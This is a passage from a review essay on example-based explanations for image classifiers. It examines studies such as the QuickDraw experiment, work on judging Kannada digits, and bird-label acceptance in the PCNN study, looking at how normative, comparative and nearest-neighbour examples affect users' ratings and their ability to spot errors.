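Users may not ask for contrasting examples even when these would help. *Why do learners underutilize interleaving*, which reports experiments with easily confused mushrooms, starts from the observation that learners prefer to study one category at a time to find what its members have in common. If AI users have the same preference, their ratings of normative and comparative examples will not reliably show which ones help them judge a label.

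### Where the comparison with learning breaks down

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave learners the correct labels, either with the pictures or as feedback soon after they guessed. An AI user is unsure of the item's class and may never learn it, so she can't know which kind of comparison she is making. When she compares the photograph with a Caspian Tern, the comparison is within-category if the label is right and between-category if it is wrong.

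Many of the learners also had much more practice than an AI user would. The students who learned birds or faces studied dozens of pictures with feedback, then had to name new ones from memory. An AI user may see a handful of pictures once, without feedback, but she can keep looking at them while she decides. Even after 36 trials with feedback, the students in Higgins and Ross's study classified fewer than half of the new birds correctly. Choosing between two species with examples in view should be easier than choosing among six families from memory, but their scores are a reason to doubt that a newcomer would prefer the right tern 80 percent of the time.

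Correct labels also meant that learners who looked for a reason always had a true one to find. In the robot experiments, people asked to explain why a robot was a Glorp found a perfect rule more often than people asked to compare robots. An AI user who asks herself why a photograph shows a Caspian Tern may come up with reasons just as easily when the label is wrong and the bird is an Elegant Tern, especially if she can compare it only with Caspian Terns.

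## The QuickDraw experiment: perceived capability after a failed guess

Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook used QuickDraw to study what people think of a program that has just guessed their drawing or failed to, and whether normative or comparative examples change that opinion. An experiment on the game can't test whether examples help people catch errors, because players know what they meant to draw and so already know whether a guess is right.

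### The game and the examples

In each round, the game picks a concept at random from a fixed list, and the player has 20 seconds to sketch it while a neural network tries to guess it. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (2026) analysed 2.6 billion of these sketches, covering 344 concepts and drawn between November 2016 and December 2019. The median sketch took 9.6 seconds. People who draw that fast leave things out, so a failed guess may be due to the player, the network or both.

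Cai and colleagues added explanations to the live game and studied 1,150 users. Their software automatically took examples from the network's training set, so players saw other people's sketches. The normative examples came from the true class, and the comparative ones came from the closest competing classes, including the wrongly predicted class after a failed guess.

Delaney and colleagues mention that a player might see comparative examples from three classes at once. Yuan and Bertini, in *Context Sight*, give an adapted version of such a screen in a set of slides. Their imaginary model scores a sketch as 90 percent pear, 88 percent onion, 80 percent potato and 70 percent avocado, and the next slide shows the closest match from each of the first three classes. The scores are clearly illustrative, since they add up to far more than 100 percent. After a failed attempt at an avocado, a player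 shown comparative examples would see a pear, an onion and a potato, while a player shown normative examples would see only avocados.

It is less clear how the software chose which avocados to show. Delaney and colleagues describe the normative examples as similar to the player's sketch, but Microsoft's caption refers to drawings that taught the system, which could equally mean typical ones. A player who left out the stone could spot the omission by looking at typical avocados. The drawings most similar to hers may lack the stone too, so she may wonder why the network failed to recognize hers.

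The abstract by Cai and colleagues gives the number of users, the two kinds of example and the direction of the results. The result for correct guesses comes from Delaney and colleagues, and the rule for choosing classes comes from Singh and colleagues. None of these accounts reports the group sizes, how the experimenters assigned people to groups, the question wording or the effect sizes.

If players were randomly assigned the examples they saw, the examples probably caused the differences in ratings. If players could choose whether to open an explanation, those who did may already have liked the program more.

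Effect sizes matter because an experiment with this many people can detect small differences. An experimenter who compares two groups of n people each, using the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, has about a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations if

n ≈ 15.7 / d²

Three equal groups would have had about 383 people each, enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which most researchers would call small. If only a fifth of those people had experienced a failed guess, the experiment could have reliably detected only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more.

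### What the players reported

After a failed guess, players who received normative examples felt they understood the system better and rated its capability higher. Cai and colleagues write that comparative examples "did not always improve perceptions of the algorithm". Delaney and colleagues report that explanations had no effect after correct guesses.

| Guess | Examples shown | Role of their class | Effect on players' ratings |
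|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | normative | true | higher felt understanding and perceived capability |
| wrong | comparative | predicted, and other competing classes | no reliable improvement |
| right | normative | predicted and true | none |
| right | comparative | competing classes only | none |

The lack of an effect after correct guesses makes sense. When the network has just recognised a player's avocado, she has no mistake to understand, so more drawings of avocados will tell her little. She probably also thinks well of the program already, which leaves less room for her rating to rise.

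The result for comparative examples is harder to interpret, because they may have improved only some ratings or helped only some players. Cai and colleagues don't say in the abstract that comparative examples lowered anyone's opinion. Only a direct comparison of the two groups can establish that normative examples worked better. With 383 people in each group, for example, a gain of 0.25 standard deviations from normative examples would be clearly significant and a gain of 0.13 from comparative examples would not, but the difference between the two gains wouldn't be significant either.

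Later papers have described the result with more confidence than the original. Cai and colleagues wrote that the comparative examples had "possibly" exposed the AI's limitations, but Jin and colleagues leave out the "possibly". *Comparables XAI* (2026) cites the experiment as finding that comparative examples reveal AI limitations more effectively than normative ones. Cai and colleagues offered this only as a guess about why comparative examples had disappointed. To confirm it, they would have had to ask players what the program couldn't do and check the answers, because a rating of how capable the program seems doesn't show whether players understood its limitations.

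### The surprise explanation

Cai and colleagues suggest that comparative examples sometimes exposed the algorithm's limitations and may have surprised players. For example, a player might draw an avocado and then see what the network took it for. If the examples are pears, she can see the resemblance and may forgive the mistake. If they are helicopters, she learns that the network missed something obvious, and her opinion of it falls. Across many players, the gains and losses could roughly cancel out, which would fit a result in which comparative examples helped only some of the time.

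Other experiments support the idea that people judge a system more harshly for failing at something easy. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two of them. In one, by Papenmeier and colleagues, a predictive model's mistakes lowered people's view of its accuracy more when the researchers had called the task easy than when they had called it hard or impossible. Raux and Dreyfuss found something similar. The 2026 paper also hypothesized in advance that errors on easy tasks reduce people's use of AI more because such errors are more surprising. Comparative examples could have this effect in QuickDraw because they indicate to players whether the network failed on a close call or on an easy sketch.

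*AI just keeps guessing* (2025) describes surprise of this kind among children who solved visual puzzles and watched a generative AI system attempt them. The children expected it to succeed, partly because they had found the puzzles easy themselves. Its wrong answers still surprised them after repeated failures, though one child eventually predicted that it might solve the next puzzle "faster but incorrectly". These children were surprised by the failures themselves. In QuickDraw, players who saw normative examples had also just watched the network fail, so the surprise explanation holds only if the comparative sketches caused some further surprise.

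A chatbot experiment is a closer parallel because it varied the explanation. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people judged statements that came with citations, code or no explanation. They rated wrong statements least accurate with citations and most accurate with no explanation. For correct statements, explanations tended to raise the ratings. Yet people rated the chatbot less reliable overall with citations than with code, and the paper suggests that citations may have made the errors more noticeable. An explanation that exposes errors well may therefore make the whole system look worse. The parallel is imperfect because the citations helped people recognise that a statement was wrong, whereas QuickDraw players already knew the guess was wrong and could learn only how bad the mistake was.

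Surprise might also explain why comparative examples didn't reliably raise felt understanding. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), people learned how a robot would behave, some of them with examples that illustrated common misconceptions. These examples did not significantly raise people's ratings of their own understanding. The researchers suggest that the examples confused people because they often contradicted what people believed. In pilot sessions, participants had often rated tests as more informative when the tests confirmed their beliefs. In QuickDraw, a page of avocados confirms what a player already believes about avocados, while a page of pears contradicts her belief that she drew an avocado. The robot study is only weak support for this explanation, since the researchers proposed the confusion after they had found no effect.

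The surprise explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Researchers could test it fairly easily on QuickDraw. They could ask one group of people to rate how closely each comparative sketch resembled the player's own, then check whether players judged the program less capable when the resemblance was poor.

### The several-classes explanation

Delaney and colleagues suggest instead that comparative examples may have failed because players saw items from several contrasting classes at once. They have no data on this, but there are reasons to take it seriously. A player who sees one pear, one onion and one potato has three separate comparisons to make. From one pear, she also can't tell which features are typical of pears, a problem that larger groups of examples seemed to ease in Edwards and colleagues' robot experiments. Three unrelated objects might also make the network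 seem to be guessing at random. Microsoft's design guideline, whose references include the QuickDraw study, lists too many examples as a common pitfall.

The QuickDraw experiment can't separate this explanation from surprise, because the two sets of examples differed both in which classes they came from and in how many classes they covered. A follow-up could add a group of players who see several sketches from only the predicted class, such as three pears. If the number of classes was the problem, three pears should improve opinions about as much as three avocados do. If surprise was the problem, three pears should improve opinions when they look like the player's sketch, but objects that look nothing like it should not.

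The two explanations also overlap, because every extra class is another chance of an absurd picture. If each competing class has a probability r of looking absurd to the player, and the classes are independent, the probability that at least one of m classes looks absurd is

1 − (1 − r)ᵐ

If r is 0.2, the chance of seeing something absurd is 20 percent for a player shown one class and 49 percent for a player shown three. Showing fewer classes could therefore improve ratings even if surprise were the only cause. To isolate surprise, a researcher would have to show every player a single competing class and vary only how much it resembled the sketch.

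### What the two sets of sketches told players

Both explanations involve a problem with the comparative examples, but the normative examples may simply have been more useful. After a failed guess, a player who sees the avocados other people drew for the same prompt can use them the next time she has to draw one. Seeing pears tells her more about the error, because they are what the network mistook her sketch for, but it doesn't show her what a successful avocado would look like.

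The avocado drawings also make the network look capable regardless of its ability. People drew them, and the labels come from the prompts those people were given. Because the normative rule searches only within the class "avocado", it would return avocados even if the network had learned nothing. A player who concludes from them that the program can recognize an avocado is giving it credit for drawings and labels that people produced. The comparative examples depend on the network's scores, and a bad network would tend to produce ridiculous ones. This difference alone could explain the ratings, even if surprise and the number of classes played no special role.

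The experimenters could test this by showing some players avocados picked at random from the training set, with the same caption. If these players thought as highly of the program as players who saw the usual examples, the improvement would not depend on how well the network measures similarity.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) used a similar control. It compared "actionable" explanations, which people could use in the task, with "placebic" ones, which had the form of an explanation but no useful content. In the final test, people who had received actionable explanations made an average error of 2.52 per selection, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for those given no explanation. But the three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice session. Ratings of a drawing program's capability might also fail to reflect differences in how useful its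 explanations are.

### Whether a higher opinion is a good result

Showing a player drawings of avocados does not make the network better at recognising sketches, and its failed guess is a reason to think less of it. So it seems odd, at first, to count a player's higher opinion of the network as a success.

The case in favour is that people may read too much into one failure. A hurried sketch is a poor test of a program, and a player who gives up on it after one bad guess may end up with a less accurate opinion of it than a player whose confidence recovers. QuickDraw also relies on players' goodwill to contribute sketches to a public research collection, and players who think the program is hopeless have less reason to carry on.

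How far a player's opinion of the network should recover after a failed guess depends on what the examples reveal about her own sketch. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the network recognises 90 percent or 60 percent of ordinary sketches, so she estimates its accuracy at 75 percent. If it then fails to recognise her avocado, her estimate should drop to 66 percent, because a network with 60 percent accuracy is four times as likely to fail as one with 90 percent accuracy (0.4 against 0.1).

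Now she sees some typical avocados and realises that she forgot the stone. Perhaps the better network would fail on half of such incomplete sketches and the worse one on 70 percent. The failure is then much weaker evidence against the network, so her estimate should rise from 66 to 72.5 percent, which is still lower than before she started. If her sketch was good, the avocados give her no reason to revise her estimate, and it should stay at 66 percent.

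However, people may become more forgiving of errors whether or not there is an excuse. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports two experiments, with 349 participants in total, on a network that classified handwritten digits. People who received explanations by example judged its misclassifications to be more correct. If those examples came from the class the network had wrongly chosen, as they do in most decision aids, they could have made a wrong label look reasonable. The normative examples in QuickDraw came from the true class, so they could not have had this effect, but they may have made people more lenient for other reasons. Delaney and colleagues worry more generally that explanations can make people more satisfied with a system without giving them any insight into how it works.

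Designers sometimes want people to have a lower opinion of an AI's capability. The children's puzzle study was meant to help children identify reasoning errors in generative AI, and its participants started with very high expectations. One said that "AI kind of knows everything". An explanation that left such a child more impressed after a wrong answer would have defeated the study's purpose. The comparative examples in QuickDraw might suit this purpose, if they really did show people what the network could not do.

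Higher ratings alone are therefore not much of a success. They would be a good result if the players who rated the network more highly were mostly those who had drawn badly, or if their new ratings were closer to its measured accuracy. Researchers could check both, because the game stores the sketches and records how often the network succeeds.

### Limits of the experiment

Both outcomes known from the experiment are self-reports, so they don't show whether players could predict how the network would label their next sketch. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) concludes from its own results and earlier work that subjective measures, such as preferences, do not necessarily match or predict objective outcomes.

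The result also seems to rest on a single experiment. Later papers cite it, but none appears to have directly replicated it. Delaney and colleagues reused QuickDraw sketches, but to study how people would edit mislabeled images. Without a replication, it is unclear whether the advantage of normative examples depends on details of the original interface, such as its captions or the number of sketches it showed.

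A player also loses nothing by thinking too highly of a drawing game, so she has little reason to examine the examples critically. People who use a medical aid have more at stake, and examples don't always make them feel better informed. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants rated their understanding of a decision aid at 4.82 on average when it explained its advice with examples, and at 5.20 when it gave them the Centor score, an established clinical checklist for sore throats. People may have found a familiar checklist easier to understand than any AI, whether or not it used examples, because the ratings did not differ significantly among the AI-based aid's three types of explanation.

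The most serious obstacle to applying the result to decision aids is that their users don't know the right answer. After a wrong label, they would see normative examples from the predicted class, whereas QuickDraw players saw examples from the true class.

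## Understanding why the AI made a mistake

"Understanding" a system's mistakes can mean noticing that a label is wrong, knowing why it is wrong, or predicting which items the system will mislabel. Someone who relies on a decision aid has to notice an error before asking what caused it, and may notice it without being able to explain it. An engineer who has traced one mistake to its cause may still be unable to say which future pictures the program will get wrong. Examples that help with one of these tasks can be useless for another, or even make it harder.

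### Spotting, explaining and predicting errors

Nematov and colleagues describe a mistake that shows how these abilities differ. Their classifier sorted pictures into dogs and fish, and it labelled a fish "dog" in a picture with a person. Anyone who can recognise a fish can spot this mistake, but explaining it requires knowing something about the classifier. It had probably learned from many pictures of dogs with people and few of fish with people, and so treated a person as a sign of a dog. Someone who knows this can also predict that the classifier will mislabel other fish in pictures with people.

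To spot a wrong label, a person needs to know about the item, not the program. An ornithologist can reject an incorrect "Caspian Tern" label without knowing that a neural network produced it.

To explain an error, a person has to make a claim about its cause, which implies that the label would have been different if some feature of the picture or some part of the training set had been different. For example, an engineer could test whether a person in a picture of a fish caused the error by cropping the person out and running the classifier again.

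To predict an AI's errors, a person needs a pattern that extends to new items but doesn't need to know its cause. A birdwatcher who notices that an app keeps failing at dusk can predict its failures quite well, whether the cause is the dim light or the way birds sit when they roost.

The table shows what examples of each class can contribute.

| Examples from | Spotting the error | Explaining it | Predicting others |
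|---|---|---|---|
| predicted class | a poor match is a reason for doubt | may share the feature that misled the network | similar items may get the same wrong label |
| true class | a better match points to the right label | show what the item lacks, or what the training set lacks | show which members of the class the network rarely saw |
| other competing classes | may distract, since none of them is right | show whether the network had other candidates | show which further mix-ups are likely |

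Examples from the true class are most useful to someone who already knows the label is wrong. The user of a decision aid sees them as examples of just another possible class.

### Neighbours that make a wrong label look better

In *Play MNIST For Me!*, people rated a network's wrong labels for handwritten digits as more correct when they saw training examples. The examples came from what the researchers call a twin system. In such a system, a second program searches the training set for images that the network treated in a similar way. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, describe a version that compares images by how their features count towards a class. If hₖ(x) is the k-th number in the network's representation of image x, and wₖ is the weight of that number in the class's score, the search compares the products

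cₖ(x) = wₖ · hₖ(x)

instead of the hₖ(x) themselves. A feature that the network detects but ignores when it scores the class then has no effect on which examples people see. This version takes its neighbours from the predicted class, and the examples in *Play MNIST For Me!* probably came from that class too.

In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) report that examples raised people's ratings of wrong labels but had no similar effect on correct ones, and that people still recognised the wrong labels as wrong.

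The higher ratings could mean that people understood why the network made the mistake. Suppose it labels a 6 with a very short stem as a 0, and the nearest training images are 0s with small tails. A viewer can see what misled the network, and she may judge the mistake less harshly because it seems easy to make. But the same images could also persuade her that the 6 is a passable 0. Either reaction would raise her rating of the label, so we can't tell from the ratings which one people had.

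Handwritten 0s vary in width, slant and neatness, and the search selects the ones closest to this 6, so there is a real risk that these examples will persuade people that the label "0" is correct. The 6's short stem should have revealed the mistake, but next to three 0s with tails it looks like ordinary variation in handwriting.

The experimenters also varied how often the network was wrong, from 3 to 60 percent of the time. Once the error rate rose above about 4 percent, people trusted the classifier less and found it less reasonable. They had evidently noticed how often it failed. Knowing this lets people roughly predict its future accuracy, but not which items it will get wrong.

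Being lenient about a mislabeled 6 does little harm to people who have read digits since childhood. In their 2022 experiment, Ford and Keane asked 96 native English speakers to judge labels for ordinary digits and for digits in Kannada, an Indian script the participants couldn't read. Each set had 12 correct labels and 9 wrong ones, and the three nearest training images appeared beside each item. People took longer over the Kannada digits and found it harder to tell correct labels from wrong ones, even though the experimenters had first shown them an average image of every digit with its name.

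An English reader knows that a 2 can have a loop at the bottom and still be a 2, while a closed loop at the top would make it a different number. A newcomer to Kannada can't tell whether a small difference between two characters is just handwriting or makes them different digits. Three neighbours that all resemble the item are little help, because they don't show how much a digit can vary and still be the same digit. But everyone in this experiment saw neighbours, so we can't tell from it whether people would have judged the Kannada digits better or worse without them.

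### Choosing more representative examples

Ford and Keane designed their 2025 method for people in this position. It still shows three examples from the predicted class, but it looks for representative ones. For each class, it takes 1,000 training images and uses a program called LIME to find the patches of each image on which the network relied most. It keeps the patches that recur across images and that affect the network's confidence when it masks them. It then reduces these to a handful of masks, M₁, M₂ and so on, each of which equals 1 inside an important region and 0 elsewhere. It also builds a prototype of the class, P, by taking the median brightness of each pixel over all the training images. Every candidate example N then gets the score

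L(N) = Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two images pixel by pixel, so only differences from the prototype inside the important regions count toward the score. The three candidates with the lowest scores become the explanation.

The new item does not appear in this formula. According to one passage of the paper, the method scores every training image in the class. If so, everyone who sees the label "4" will see the same three 4s, whatever the item looks like. According to another passage, the method first retrieves candidates by similarity, which would give the item some influence. Either way, the chosen examples were farther from the item on average than its nearest neighbours were (6.87 compared with 4.92), but closer to the prototype (4.14 compared with 5.55).

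The 98 participants, again native English speakers, judged 36 Kannada digits, half of which the network had mislabeled. One group saw the nearest examples from the predicted class, and the other saw representative examples from that class.

| Measure | Nearest examples | Representative examples |
|---|---|---|
| average rating of wrong labels (1 to 5, higher = more correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| average rating of correct labels (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
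| judgements that were right | 65% | 70% |
| judgements that were wrong | 21% | 17% |
| seconds per item | 15.7 | 12.9 |

Representative examples lowered people's ratings of wrong labels and barely changed their ratings of correct ones, as expected from the likelihood argument for typical examples. The drop for wrong labels was about 0.6 standard deviations, which is fairly large, but accuracy improved only modestly, by about two correct judgements per person over 36 items.

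The participants gave no sign of noticing the improvement. The two groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they found the examples, how much they trusted the system or how satisfied they were with it, so a designer relying on these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better set. Both groups found examples much less helpful beside wrong labels (3.1 to 3.3 out of 5) than beside correct ones (4.3 to 4.4).

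No participants judged the digits without examples or with examples of a competing class, so we know only that representative examples are better than the nearest ones. The method also suits digits unusually well, because every digit is centred on a plain background and the median image still looks like a digit. The median of hundreds of bird photographs would be a blur, and Ford and Keane accept that the method may work less well on natural images.

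### Tracing an error to the training set

The participants who judged Kannada digits had to spot errors but did not have to identify their causes. To help people find the cause of a known error, *AIDE* shows supporting and opposing examples from both the predicted class and the true class.

For the fish that the classifier had labeled "dog", the examples supporting the label were dogs pictured with people, and those opposing it were fish pictured with people. Other fish supported the label by contrast, because their pictures lacked the feature that the classifier associated with dogs.

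An engineer who saw only the supporting dogs might notice the people in the pictures, but she might also notice grass and collars, and she couldn't tell which of these caused the mistake. The opposing fish help her rule some out. If grass were the cause, it should appear in the fish pictures too. People appear with both the dogs and the fish, so they are the most likely cause.

Some errors have a simpler cause, such as a mislabeled training example. If the supporting examples include a picture of a fish labeled "dog", the engineer can correct the label and retrain the classifier.

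To check their explanation, Nematov and colleagues looked through other errors and found more mislabeled pictures of fish that included people. But they didn't compare how often people appear in mislabeled and correctly labeled fish pictures, which weakens this evidence. If people appeared in 30 percent of both groups, their presence would not explain the errors.

A separate test gives firmer evidence because the researchers introduced the cause themselves. They added 110 French messages to a collection of text messages that had none, labeling 88 as spam and 22 as legitimate, and the classifier learned to treat French as a sign of spam. When *AIDE* explained the classifier's labels for new French messages, 99 percent of the supporting spam examples and 90 percent of the opposing legitimate examples were French. A plain ranking by influence did about as well on this rule, with 93 and 91 percent.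 On another rule the researchers introduced, which concerned short messages with a question mark, that ranking reached only 52 and 74 percent, compared with 88 and 80 percent for *AIDE*.

These figures show that *AIDE* put the right clue in front of the user, but not that a person would notice it. The user study could have tested this, but it collected only opinions. Its 33 unpaid volunteers, who ranged from professors to master's students, looked at explanations of a correct, a wrong and an ambiguous prediction, then rated how far they agreed with statements about the explanations. For the wrong prediction, 26 of the 33 agreed that the explanation had helped them understand it, compared with 31 for the correct one. According to the paper's text, everyone thought the use of contrast had improved their understanding, but its table of answers lists one person as neutral.

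The study had no control group. Nematov and colleagues explain that they left out other methods because participants might have guessed which answers the researchers wanted. But people who see only one method and hear in detail how it works can guess just as easily. The study therefore shows only that most volunteers liked the explanations and felt they understood the prediction. A better test would combine the volunteer study with the planted rules. The researchers could show one group the examples from *AIDE* and another group the nearest examples from the predicted class, then ask everyone to name the rule. They would know who was right because they had planted the rule themselves.

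### Predicting the next failure

In the prediction test by Glasgow and colleagues, a classifier sorted pictures, mostly of sport, into baseball and not baseball. The 149 participants saw 60 pictures in three rounds of 20. For each picture, they said whether they thought it was about baseball, predicted how the classifier had labeled it, and then learned the classifier's label.

In the second and third rounds, one group also saw each picture's four nearest neighbours. To find these, the experimenters used t-SNE, a technique that places similar items close together on a map, to reduce the 4,096 numbers describing each picture to two. The neighbours could come from the predicted class, the true class or both. The experimenters deliberately chose pictures whose neighbours often belonged to a different class from the picture.

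| Round | Correct predictions out of 20, no neighbours | Correct predictions out of 20, neighbours from round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The advantage in the last round is statistically clear, but its practical value is less certain. The classifier labelled 14 of the 20 pictures correctly in every round, so anyone who always predicted that it would be right would have scored 14. People who weren't shown neighbours scored lower than that, and people who were shown them scored only slightly higher.

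The total also doesn't show how people earned their points. One person could score 14 by never predicting a failure, and another by foreseeing three of the six failures and raising three false alarms. The second person would be far more useful for checking the classifier's work.

People who saw neighbours had the largest advantage over the other group on pictures where most of the neighbours belonged to the class that the classifier chose. They tended to do worse than the other group when few of the neighbours belonged to that class. They seem to have assumed that the classifier would label a picture "baseball" if most of its neighbours showed baseball. This is a sensible way to predict a program that treats similar pictures alike, but people can do it without knowing which features the program uses to compare pictures. The neighbours also stayed on the screen throughout the last two rounds,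 so the experiment doesn't show whether people could have predicted failures without them.

A few participants developed more specific theories. One of the more successful participants wrote that the field and the players' uniforms seemed to matter more than bats and gloves. The experimenters could have tested this theory by editing the uniforms out of some pictures. One of the less successful participants said that only their confusion had changed.

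Glasgow and colleagues found, unexpectedly, that the neighbours made people worse at judging whether a picture showed baseball. In the first round, before the neighbours appeared, people in the neighbour group were right 98.9 percent of the time. This fell to 92.4 percent once they saw the neighbours, then rose slightly to 93.4 percent, while the group without neighbours stayed at about 98 percent. On one picture, only 56 percent of the people with neighbours were right, compared with 99 percent of those without.

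Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to see the pictures as the classifier did, which they call "mechanomorphizing". But participants answered two similar questions about each picture, one about their own view and one about the classifier's, so some may simply have let one answer influence the other. The first interpretation is more worrying for a decision aid, because a user whose own judgement moves towards the classifier's will find it harder to spot its mistakes, even if she has become better at predicting its labels. If neighbours can change what people see in a photograph of a ball game, they could do so more easily with a rare bird or a faint shadow on an X-ray.

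Participants who saw the neighbours made better predictions but rated their confidence slightly lower, at 4.75 out of 7 compared with 4.89, so the neighbours did not make them overconfident.

### The nearest member of a class or the most typical

Ford and Keane found that typical examples were better for spotting errors, and they cite Delaney and colleagues to support their choice. Delaney and colleagues also studied typical examples, but they investigated a different question. They had people produce explanations, whereas the other experiments had people look at explanations.

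Forty-two computer science students each edited 50 mislabeled digits, knowing both the predicted class and the true class. Half were told only to help the program label the image correctly, and the other half were told to make the smallest changes that would do so. In a pilot study, five more students edited 30 mislabeled QuickDraw sketches with the first instruction. Four algorithms then altered the same images to get them labeled correctly.

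Even when told to change as little as possible, people made larger changes to the digits than three of the four algorithms did. The fourth, Revise, redraws the image with a generative network, and its changes were about as large as people's or larger. People's edits also led to much higher classifier scores for the correct class. On the digits, the average score was 0.94 after people's edits and at most 0.66 after an algorithm's. On the sketches, the figures were 0.71 and 0.34.

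When the network labeled a sketch of a helicopter "mushroom", people drew in the rotor blades, while the algorithms altered a few pixels in ways that nobody could see. When it gave the same label to a pizza that the player hadn't had time to finish, people completed the drawing.

One detail of the analysis may have strengthened the finding that people's edits bring an image closer to prototypes of the correct class. Before comparing people with algorithms, the researchers averaged all the edits of each image. If I is the original and I′₁ to I′ₙ are the edited versions, then

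‖(1/n) Σᵢ I′ᵢ − I‖ ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ ‖I′ᵢ − I‖

so the average image is never further from the original than the separate edits are on average. Averaging therefore can't explain why people's changes were larger. It could, however, make the edits look more typical than they were, because it smooths away the quirks of individual hands. Some of the other measures also show little difference. The researchers used the 50 altered digits to train a simple classifier and scored it on a scale where 100 means as accurate as one trained on 50 real prototypes. The digits that people had edited scored 50.05, and those from the best algorithm scored 49.25.

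The larger edits may also reflect the task more than how people think about mistakes. The students apparently couldn't test an edit on the network, so they couldn't know how small a change would be enough. Drawing an unmistakable 5 was therefore the safest choice, whatever they believed about why the network labeled the digit a 3.

The study only weakly supports Ford and Keane's method of showing typical examples of the predicted class. The students moved their images towards the true class, which a decision aid can't identify. They also made examples rather than learning from them, so the study doesn't show that a typical example would have helped anyone understand a mistake. Ford and Keane's own experiment is much better evidence for their method.

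The editing study is more useful to someone who already knows the true class. If people repair a mislabeled helicopter by adding rotor blades, a helicopter with clear rotor blades is a sensible example to show beside it. This may partly explain why QuickDraw players felt they understood the system better after a failed guess when they saw examples of what they had tried to draw. Several typical helicopters would be better than one, since all of them would have blades while their other features varied.

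The nearest examples can help explain a mistake. A typical mushroom beside the bladeless helicopter shows that the label is wrong, but not why the network produced it. The nearest mushrooms might be lopsided ones with long, thin stalks, and an engineer who saw them could guess that the helicopter's tail was mistaken for a stalk. Because the nearest examples resemble the item, they are bad at exposing an error but informative about its cause, at least when the network's measure of similarity matches people's. A decision aid could show typical members of the predicted class while the user decides whether to accept the label, and the nearest ones only after she has rejected it and wants to know what caused the error.

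## Accepting or rejecting the AI's label

Examples from the predicted class can lead people to accept wrong labels. In a 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues, people who saw only such examples accepted 66.78 percent of the wrong bird labels. Their later paper, *PCNN*, gives this rate as 81.5 percent, the figure most often cited. That figure is too high because it is the share of all labels, right and wrong, that people accepted in the 2022 study.

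People who saw neighbours still accepted two in three wrong labels, compared with 58.78 percent in a group who saw the label and its confidence score but no neighbours. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate overall, because the people with neighbours also accepted more of the right labels. The neighbours seem to have made people accept labels more often, whether or not the labels were right.

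Nguyen and colleagues ran the same experiment on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of mostly familiar things that people can recognise for themselves, such as dogs, teapots and wall clocks. People who saw neighbours from the predicted class were right 75.76 percent of the time, and people who saw none were right 81.56 percent of the time. The published figures imply that the first group accepted about 44 percent of wrong labels and the second about 29 percent. But each group judged a different classifier's labels on different pictures, so part of the gap may be due to one classifier making more obvious mistakes.

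Another group in the 2022 study did better without seeing any other species. The classifier this group used, CHM-Corr, compares small patches of the new photograph with patches of the training photographs, and boxes on the screen marked the five best-matching pairs. A control group saw the same photographs without the boxes. The table gives the results for birds. Some of its acceptance rates are calculated from the published overall rates, given that half the labels were wrong.

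| Examples shown with the label | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90% | 59% | 65.5% |
| nearest neighbours, predicted class | 96% | 67% | 64.8% |
| CHM-Corr neighbours, predicted class, no boxes | 93% | 61% | 65.7% |
| CHM-Corr neighbours, predicted class, with boxes | 86% | 47% | 69.7% |

The boxes gave people something specific to check. If a box on the new bird's head is matched to a box on a branch, the user has a reason to doubt the label even if the two birds look alike. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that boxes on background or uninformative patches may have lowered people's confidence in this way. They also suggest that the neighbours helped because they were more varied, but variety can't explain the difference between the last two rows, since both groups saw the same pictures. A designer who wants people to accept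 fewer wrong labels can therefore add boxes instead of showing more classes.

### Choosing one neighbour from each probable class

In *PCNN*, Nguyen and colleagues tried the other approach, which was to show the competing classes. Their examples, called probable-class nearest neighbours, include one picture from the predicted class and one from each of several competing classes, so the set is partly normative and mostly comparative. The same pictures also help to choose the label, in five steps:

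1. The classifier scores all 200 species, and the program keeps the ten with the highest scores.
2. Within each of the ten, the program finds the training photograph closest to the new one, using straight-line distance in the last layer's representation space.
3. The second network, known as the comparator, gives each of these neighbours a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to match the new photograph's species.
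4. The program multiplies each species' score by the comparator's number and sorts the ten species again. The species with the highest product becomes the label.
5. The user sees the neighbours from the first five species in the new order.

In one of their examples, the photograph shows a Lazuli Bunting, a small blue and orange bird. The classifier had ranked it third.

| Species | Classifier's score | Comparator's number | Product |
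|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo Bunting | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Blue Grosbeak | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Lazuli Bunting | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Florida Jay | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tennessee Warbler | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The predicted class changes from Indigo Bunting to Lazuli Bunting, the correct species. Over the whole test set, this re-ranking raised accuracy from 85.83 to 88.59 percent. The predicted class in the user study was therefore the one with the highest product, which was not always the classifier's first choice.

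The jay and the warbler are still among the five even though the classifier gave them very low scores. This probably happens often. When the researchers dropped every species with a score below 1 percent, only about 2.5 of the ten remained per photograph, and accuracy hardly changed. On a typical photograph, then, about half of a five-picture display would show species that scored below 1 percent. These pictures take up space, and an implausible alternative could even make the predicted species look like a better match than it is.

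In the classifier's original ranking, the true species was among the first five for 97.48 percent of test photographs. So when the label was wrong, the true species was among the next four about 80 percent of the time. The re-ranking may have changed that share somewhat, but in a fair number of trials the user was comparing the bird with five wrong species.

### The experiment with 60 volunteers

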